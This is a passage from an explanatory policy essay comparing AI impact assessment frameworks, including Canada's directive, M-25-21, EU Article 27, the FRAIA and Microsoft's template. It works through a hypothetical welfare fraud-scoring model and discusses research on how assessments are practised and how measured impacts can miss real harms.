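Companies seem to want help early in development. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, practitioners and compliance experts who tested the template said they could use it to guide design as well as to show compliance before launch. The researchers started with interviews with two compliance experts and revised the template through four further versions. In the final test, participants rated both the template and a conventional report highly for how well they suited different AI uses and jobs. Participants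 described how they would like to use the template, but the test did not measure whether they would find time for it.

### Whether companies have the knowledge

*AI governance behind the scenes*, Altiorem's summary of research involving more than 60 companies, describes four steps that most companies share when assessing a system. They decide that an assessment is due, gather information about the system, weigh its risks and benefits, and choose and test safeguards. They often repeat steps or take them in a different order. The research also casts some doubt on the assumption that developers know what regulators need.

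The second step often goes wrong when a company buys its AI. Developers may refuse to describe their training data because it is confidential, or may be unable to explain what a model does. The retailer that screens résumés knows only its applicants and the vendor knows only the model, so neither can write a full assessment alone. A law that put the duty on just one of them would miss the information the other holds.

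Companies also struggle with the fourth step. Their measures of risk are partly subjective, and a safeguard that works in a test may fail in daily use. A duty to disclose won't reveal whether a safeguard works if the company doesn't know.

There is also some evidence of the conflict of interest that worries Selbst. Altiorem reports that business units may resist when risk managers recommend restrictions, and that the decision then tends to go to senior managers. They could make a better decision because they can delay a product, but they are also responsible for its revenue.

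### Whether the records are reliable

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals about the records their organisations keep on algorithms. Record-keeping was widespread, but respondents described tension between what their organisations wanted from it and what outsiders required. Some employees resisted the practices imposed on them.

The title refers to what happens when an organisation rearranges work in order to document it. People adapt to the documentation, and some try to avoid it. An engineer who expects lawyers to read a form may raise a doubt by phone and write down only the conclusion. The form would then contain less of the reasoning that Selbst wants policymakers to learn from. The survey covered records in general, not just impact assessments, so it gives reason for caution about Selbst's second benefit but does not test it directly.

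EU law has required privacy assessments for high-risk processing since 2018. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports on interviews held in early 2025 with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, most of them in Europe. The law had greatly increased the number of assessments, but organisations often used improvised methods adapted to their own processes instead of established ones. Interviewees felt that the interests of the people whose data was processed got too little attention. They also worried that more kinds of assessment would cause fatigue.

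This is roughly what Selbst would predict for the early years of a mandate, though seven years is a long time to wait for a change of culture. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and their contacts, so other organisations may do better or worse.

### Whether the culture is changing

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that awareness of possible harms has grown, and that work on preventing them has become more professional and routine. Staff use more toolkits, guidelines and documentation than before, but many still lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often don't suit the product they are building.

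Selbst co-wrote the review with eight others, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, so it is not an independent assessment of Selbst's prediction or of the industry. The studies it covers also have limits. Most relied on interviews, about 80 per cent included participants from the United States, and only two used controlled experiments. They are good evidence of what employees think and say they do, but they can't establish that products have become less harmful.

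Deng and colleagues advise lawmakers to write rules that companies can realistically follow and to put real accountability ahead of procedural compliance. They also note that companies build expertise when they expect regulation. If so, Colorado's assessment duty may have had some effect before the state repealed it, but companies also learned from the repeal that preparing early can waste money.

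### What outsiders can see

Companies keep most of their assessments internal. A company may publish a blank form, a few totals and some case studies, as Microsoft does. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from its form before publishing it. A customer may also see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but not the assessments behind it. State filing requirements don't change this much, since California's regulator has to request an assessment before it can read one.

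Microsoft has also published 20 cards since January 2026 that describe applications and platforms, their limitations and how customers can use them responsibly. The cards are useful to buyers, but they are separate from the assessments, so readers cannot check which harms the team considered or what its reviewers objected to. Canada publishes its questionnaires, so outsiders can at least check the answers.

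Assessments occasionally become public through freedom of information laws. Under its Official Information Act, New Zealand released an assessment, written on Microsoft's template, of a government project called GovGPT. The public could not use that law to get the same kind of document from a private company.

Besides protecting trade secrets and avoiding lawsuits, companies have a security reason for withholding the full text of their assessments. Microsoft's teams write down how someone could misuse a system and how it is likely to fail. Publishing those details about the hospital software could help hackers attack it.

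A short public version would avoid most of this risk, and there is evidence that people could use one. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the US public either a short card or a full assessment report on an AI system, then asked them to write an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Readers still have to trust that the card is accurate, because the company decides what to put on it. A regulator with access to the full assessment could check the card against it.

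## One system under each framework

The fraud-scoring software from the earlier examples is a good test case because almost every framework could cover it somewhere. Suppose that in January 2027 a welfare office buys it from a vendor, which trained the model on records of past fraud investigations. The model ranks the office's 10,000 claimants, and the office withholds payment from the 500 with the highest scores while investigators look into them. As in the Dutch example, 100 of the 500 have committed fraud and 400 are honest. Half of those 400 are immigrants, although immigrants make up only a fifth of all honest claimants.

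The software does the same thing wherever the office is, but the office's obligations for using it depend mostly on which government runs the office.

### Where the law requires an assessment

A Canadian federal department would have to complete the scored questionnaire even if the model only picks people to investigate, because the Government of Canada counts opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in itself. The department would publish its answers before launching the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to get legal advice before they buy a system.

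The impact level might be lower than a claimant would expect. The Employment Insurance model scored 30 of 126 points on the older form. Suppose the office admits that its model makes judgements, the stakes are very high, the programme is under public scrutiny, the effects can last for months and the data is more sensitive, but otherwise gives the same answers. The total rises to 44 points, or 35 per cent, which is Level II. An outside expert would then have to review the system, but the software could stop payments without an official's decision. The office would need about 20 more points to reach Level III. The current form has more questions and could give a different result.

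Because the model belongs to a vendor, the office also needs access to it. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required departments to keep the right to test proprietary software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine it. The current guidance still refers to a clause on such access. The directive does not cover provincial offices, and provinces run most welfare in Canada.

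The United States has the same gap. M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal AI, presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, so a federal agency would have to assess the software before deploying it. The official who signs off could still accept the higher error rate for immigrants, and the public would not see the assessment. But the memorandum does not cover state agencies, which decide most claims for unemployment benefits and food aid.

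EU law would require a Dutch municipal welfare office to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using the model. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27 of the AI Act could wait until August 2030, because the model was on the market before December 2027. The FRIA would not need the regulator's approval. The DPIA is more likely to stop the software, because if it shows that a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the office must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing.

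### Where the office can choose

The Dutch office could also use the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). The office's staff would have to decide whether the benefits justify the harm to immigrants, and the guide's own example, a very similar algorithm, fails that test. The office could do the assessment before signing the contract, when rejecting the system would still be easy, but nobody can make it do so.

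Offices elsewhere could choose the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, UNESCO's tool, NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42005, and an office in Ontario could use the province's human rights tool. None of these five frameworks requires anyone outside the office to approve the result.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's process would not apply, because it covers only applicants for NHS medical images and the vendor needs benefit records. An agency could borrow the idea by releasing its records of past investigations, which a vendor wants for training, only to vendors that had faced a panel of claimants. A vendor that had already trained its model on another city's records would avoid the panel, just as a company with foreign scans would avoid the original process.

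The vendor may have its own assessment rules. If it followed Microsoft's, the product team would have to report the model as a sensitive use because the model affects access to welfare benefits. The office would not normally see the vendor's assessment.

The table shows how each framework would treat the software.

| Framework | Legal force | Trigger | Assessor | Method | Part given to claimants | Publication | Outside review | Consequence |
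|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Binding on federal departments | Use in an administrative decision | Department | Score | Optional; consultation earns points | Questionnaire, before launch | Expert, from Level II | Level sets the duties; Treasury Board approval only at Level IV |
| US M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | High-impact use | Agency | Documentation | Feedback, where appropriate | Inventory entry only | None; reviewer is from the same agency | Agency must stop non-compliant use, but an official can accept the risk |
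| EU Article 27 | Binding, here from August 2030 | Use of a listed high-risk system | Office | Documentation | Not required | Summary in EU database | Regulator receives the results | National penalties for neglect; no approval needed |
| Dutch FRAIA | Voluntary | Office's choice | Group of staff | Deliberation | Optional | Optional | None required | A "no" sends the group back to look for safeguards or alternatives |
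| HUDERIA | Voluntary | Office's choice | Project team | Deliberation, with graded harms | Optional | Suggested | None required | A plan for reducing harm |
| UNESCO's tool | Voluntary | Usually a purchase | Office | Documentation | Team considers whom to consult | No public register | None required | Office can refuse to buy |
| Ontario's tool | Voluntary | Office's choice | Office | Questions based on discrimination law | Consultation is one of the topics | No public register | None required | Office changes the system or its procedures |
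| NIST's framework | Voluntary | Office's choice | Office or vendor | Documentation | As the office's risk tolerance requires | Not required | Not required | Office applies its own limit |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Own policy or a contract | Office or vendor | Documentation | Optional | Optional | None, unless certified under 42001 | Depends on policy or contract |
| Microsoft's rules | Company rule | Development of a product | Vendor's team | Documentation | Encouraged | None | None outside the company | Team must follow the company's advice on sensitive uses |
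| Ada Lovelace process | Does not apply | Application for NHS images | Applicant, then committee | Deliberation | Paid patient panel | On the platform's website | Access committee | Committee can refuse the images |

Only one of the processes guarantees the people affected a meeting with the developers, and it does not apply here. None of the others, including the three that are binding, guarantees claimants a role.

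### If a private lender uses the model

If a private lender bought the same model and used its scores to decide who gets a loan, the Canadian directive and M-25-21 would not apply, because both cover only government. In practice, neither would the FRAIA, which was written for public bodies. The lender could still use Ontario's tool, NIST's framework or the ISO standard but, like the welfare office, would be free to ignore them.

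Article 27 still applies to the lender because it covers anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness. But the lender would not have to enter a summary in the EU database. The August 2030 deadline applies only to public authorities, so the lender might never need a FRIA for an older credit model whose design stays the same. It is less clear whether a fraud model that someone later uses for credit would count as an old system. The Act's entry on creditworthiness also excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so the lender might need no FRIA if it used the scores only to spot dishonest loan applications.

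California's privacy rules, which don't cover public agencies, require a risk assessment for automated decisions about finance. This requirement may apply to very little of the lender's scoring, because the underlying privacy act exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already governs. That information includes most of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan.

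American borrowers get more help from ordinary credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons and bars lenders from discriminating against people because their income comes from public assistance. The second rule could be a serious problem for a model built entirely on benefit recipients. But the act does not require the lender to assess the model before using it.

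A simpler objection to the lender's plan is also that the model predicts whom investigators will catch, not who will repay a loan. Microsoft's form would expose this, because it calls for evidence from a team that a system suits each intended use. The lender could complete a FRIA without giving any.

### What studies of several instruments found

Two reviews compare the texts of frameworks. For *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) searched academic databases and the web and contacted 242 organisations. They found 181 documents and kept the 38 that gave practical instructions for assessing AI. Sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies, five from civil society, five from companies or industry bodies and three from standards or professional bodies. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Responsible AI Risk Assessment*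 (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 frameworks that organisations published for practical use, nine of them from governments, and excludes academic proposals.

Stahl and colleagues stopped collecting their sample in September 2021, before Microsoft published its form and the Ada Lovelace Institute its study, though they discuss the institute's work separately. Xia and colleagues searched in November 2022 and included both the form and the study, along with the FRAIA, Canada's questionnaire and a draft of NIST's framework. Six of the eleven rows in the table above came too late for either review: Article 27, HUDERIA, UNESCO's tool, Ontario's tool, ISO/IEC 42005 and M-25-21.

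Within those limits, the reviews agree on many points. Most of the 38 assessments contain a list of questions, cover human rights, ethics or data protection, and propose ways to reduce harm. Many call for consulting the people affected. Only one distinguishes between short-term, medium-term and long-term risks. Stahl and colleagues found few references to penalties for skipping an assessment, since most of the documents try to persuade organisations by listing the benefits of doing one. They also object that most begin with the benefits of AI and present an assessment as a way to keep those benefits while managing the downsides. An office that begins with the benefits of AI is less likely to ask whether it should score claimants at all.

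Xia and colleagues focus more on whether a team could follow the instructions. They class 13 of the frameworks they reviewed as procedural, meaning that these set out steps, and all 13 rely on questionnaires or checklists. The answers are mostly the assessor's opinion, which Xia and colleagues think can bias the results. Only the FRAIA specifies who should take part at each stage. Only two frameworks, one from New South Wales and one from a Dutch non-profit, cover the risks that remain after a safeguard is in place or that the safeguard itself creates. For example, if the welfare office promised to finish every investigation within a week, its investigators might hurry and make more mistakes.

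Some of their classifications are doubtful. They list Microsoft's template as not covering harm reduction, although its last section asks for an initial idea for reducing each harm. They also write that no framework lists the resources each step needs, but the Ada Lovelace Institute published estimates of hours and pay for its workshops. Their counts are a fair guide to the general pattern, but a reader choosing between two frameworks would do better to read both.

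*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested what happens when people use these documents, which neither review could show. The participants were 38 students on a university course about AI and society. In an 80-minute online class in March 2023, they worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives. Each team filled in one of three forms: Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's template, or an early form from the CIO Council, a group of US federal agencies' technology chiefs. Half the teams assessed a video chatbot for general use, and the other half a version that interviews job applicants.

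Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and excitement fell slightly. The students also assigned machine learning experts more responsibility for dealing with harm, especially after using the Canadian form, which had the most detailed questions about safeguards.

The most interesting result is that the forms influenced what the students worried about. Five students who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their main worries afterwards, and nobody who used another form did. Several who used the CIO Council's form, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about them. A welfare office would probably be influenced in the same way. If its form doesn't mention claimants' children, staff may never think about how stopping a payment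 affects them.

The students had complaints about all three forms. Some didn't know enough about an imaginary product to answer the questions, a problem real teams also have early in a project. Several who used Canada's form couldn't see how their answers produced the score. One pointed out that the form asks whether a procedure exists without specifying what it must contain. The forms worked poorly for the general-purpose chatbot, because its harm depends on what each customer does with it. This is less of a problem for the fraud software, which has one clear use.

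The study is small, and Johnson and Heidari, who ran no significance tests, call their evidence preliminary. No group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion alone may have caused some of the changes. Unlike real teams, the students had no deadline to meet or product to sell.

### How a measured impact can miss the harm

If the form determines what people notice, the choice of what to measure matters. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, the five researchers who also wrote the Data & Society report on the ten components, address this choice in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They distinguish harms, which people suffer in their particular circumstances, from impacts, the effects that institutions have agreed to measure.

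Environmental assessment shows the difference. Assessors estimate how much pollution a project would add to a river. They do not measure the illness of someone who drinks the water, or the loss to a family that used to swim there. The pollution figure stands in for those harms because chemists can measure it and a regulator can act on it. Metcalf and colleagues argue that developers, experts and regulators construct such figures together, which does not make the figures false but means they reflect what these groups can measure and are willing to answer for.

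An assessment can meet its own standards and still miss what matters most. The consultants who studied Facebook's role in Myanmar recorded effects on rights such as security and privacy. According to Metcalf and colleagues, their report did not mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, although accusations about that crisis had prompted the study.

Their second case, which is similar to the welfare office, is a model that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Metcalf and colleagues discuss the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's criticism that neither event is abuse. Both are actions by neighbours or officials, so if officials have treated some families more harshly, the model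 learns to predict that they will keep doing so.

The fraud model has this flaw because the vendor trained it on past investigations. Suppose 2 per cent of immigrants and 2 per cent of other claimants commit fraud, but investigators used to check 20 per cent of immigrants and 5 per cent of everyone else. If they chose people at random within each group and caught every fraud among those they checked, they would record fraud by 0.4 per cent of immigrants and 0.1 per cent of others, so immigrants would look four times as likely to commit fraud. An accuracy test on the same records would not reveal the mistake, because the test data contains it too. The office would have to check a random sample of all claimants to detect it.

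The choice of measure causes a second problem. Most fairness tests would compare how often the model selects honest people in each group. Suppose the vendor closes the gap, so the model still selects 400 honest claimants but at the same rate in both groups. Suppose also that the office takes nine weeks to clear an immigrant, because it must translate documents, and three weeks to clear anyone else.

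| | Original model | Model with equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest immigrants investigated | 200 of 1,960 (10.2%) | 80 of 1,960 (4.1%) |
| Other honest claimants investigated | 200 of 7,840 (2.6%) | 320 of 7,840 (4.1%) |
| Weeks without payment, all honest immigrants | 1,800 | 720 |
| Weeks without payment, all other honest claimants | 600 | 960 |
| Weeks lost per 100 honest immigrants | 92 | 37 |
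| Weeks lost per 100 other honest claimants | 8 | 12 |

The measured impact has disappeared, yet honest immigrants still lose three times as many weeks of income as other honest claimants. The cause is the office's translation queue, which a test of the model can't detect. Even counting the weeks would miss some harm, because a family that stops claiming for fear of an investigation is no longer in the data.

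The office could add waiting times to its list, but it still could not know whether the list was complete. The only evidence that an assessment has found all the harms is the assessment itself, a problem Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress. They think the solution is for people with different kinds of knowledge, including those affected, to reach agreement in front of a forum that can demand changes. A claimant who had waited nine weeks would have mentioned the delay, but as the comparison table shows, few of the frameworks would have included that claimant in the assessment.

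### The case for a common measure

The example also supports the other side. Equalising the selection rates was a crude fix, but it cut the number of weeks lost by 60 per cent for honest immigrants and by 30 per cent overall. If the office had waited for a full account of every family's experience, it might have done nothing.

Enforcement also requires a common measure. A regulator can compare welfare offices' selection rates and visit the five with the worst rates, but it can't rank offices by the distress they cause. Without a common measure, an office can describe its claimants' experiences sympathetically and never admit to a problem it could be forced to fix. Xia and colleagues want more objective tools for a similar reason, as they distrust assessments that rest on the assessor's opinion.

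Metcalf and colleagues would accept much of this. They want measures as close as possible to the harm, and they regard technical tests as essential but insufficient. They disagree that a regulator could simply issue the list, because no regulator knows enough about the software or the people affected. That seems right about a final list, but it isn't a good reason to delay a minimum one. A regulator could require every office to report selection rates and weeks without payment now, and add other measures as claimants raise other harms.

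Some measures reflect harm much more directly than others. Stahl and colleagues give the example of a parole board that used machine learning forecasts in deciding whom to release. A researcher asked whether the forecasts changed the share of inmates released, the kinds of inmates released, and arrests after release. The board had introduced the forecasts gradually, so the researcher could compare cases decided with and without them. The researcher's questions are about what happened to people, which an error rate alone doesn't measure, though arrests are only a substitute for crime and depend partly on where the police patrol.

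The welfare office could do the same by introducing the software in half of its districts first. It could then compare how long cleared claimants went without payment, how many fell behind on rent and how many eligible families stopped claiming. The last figure would include some of the people who had dropped out of the data. Stahl and colleagues warn that broader ideas such as dignity and social justice are harder to capture, and comparing districts would not show how it feels to be wrongly suspected.

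Claimants could enforce some duties without any measure of harm. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* that where courts do not recognise the harm an algorithm does, a duty to assess it could give the public procedural rights. A family would then only have to show that the office had skipped the assessment or left out a required part, much as opponents of a railway can challenge an environmental statement. For this to work, the public would need access to the documents and the right to sue. A Canadian claimant could at least read the questionnaire, but an American one could not read the federal assessment or sue over it under M-25-21.
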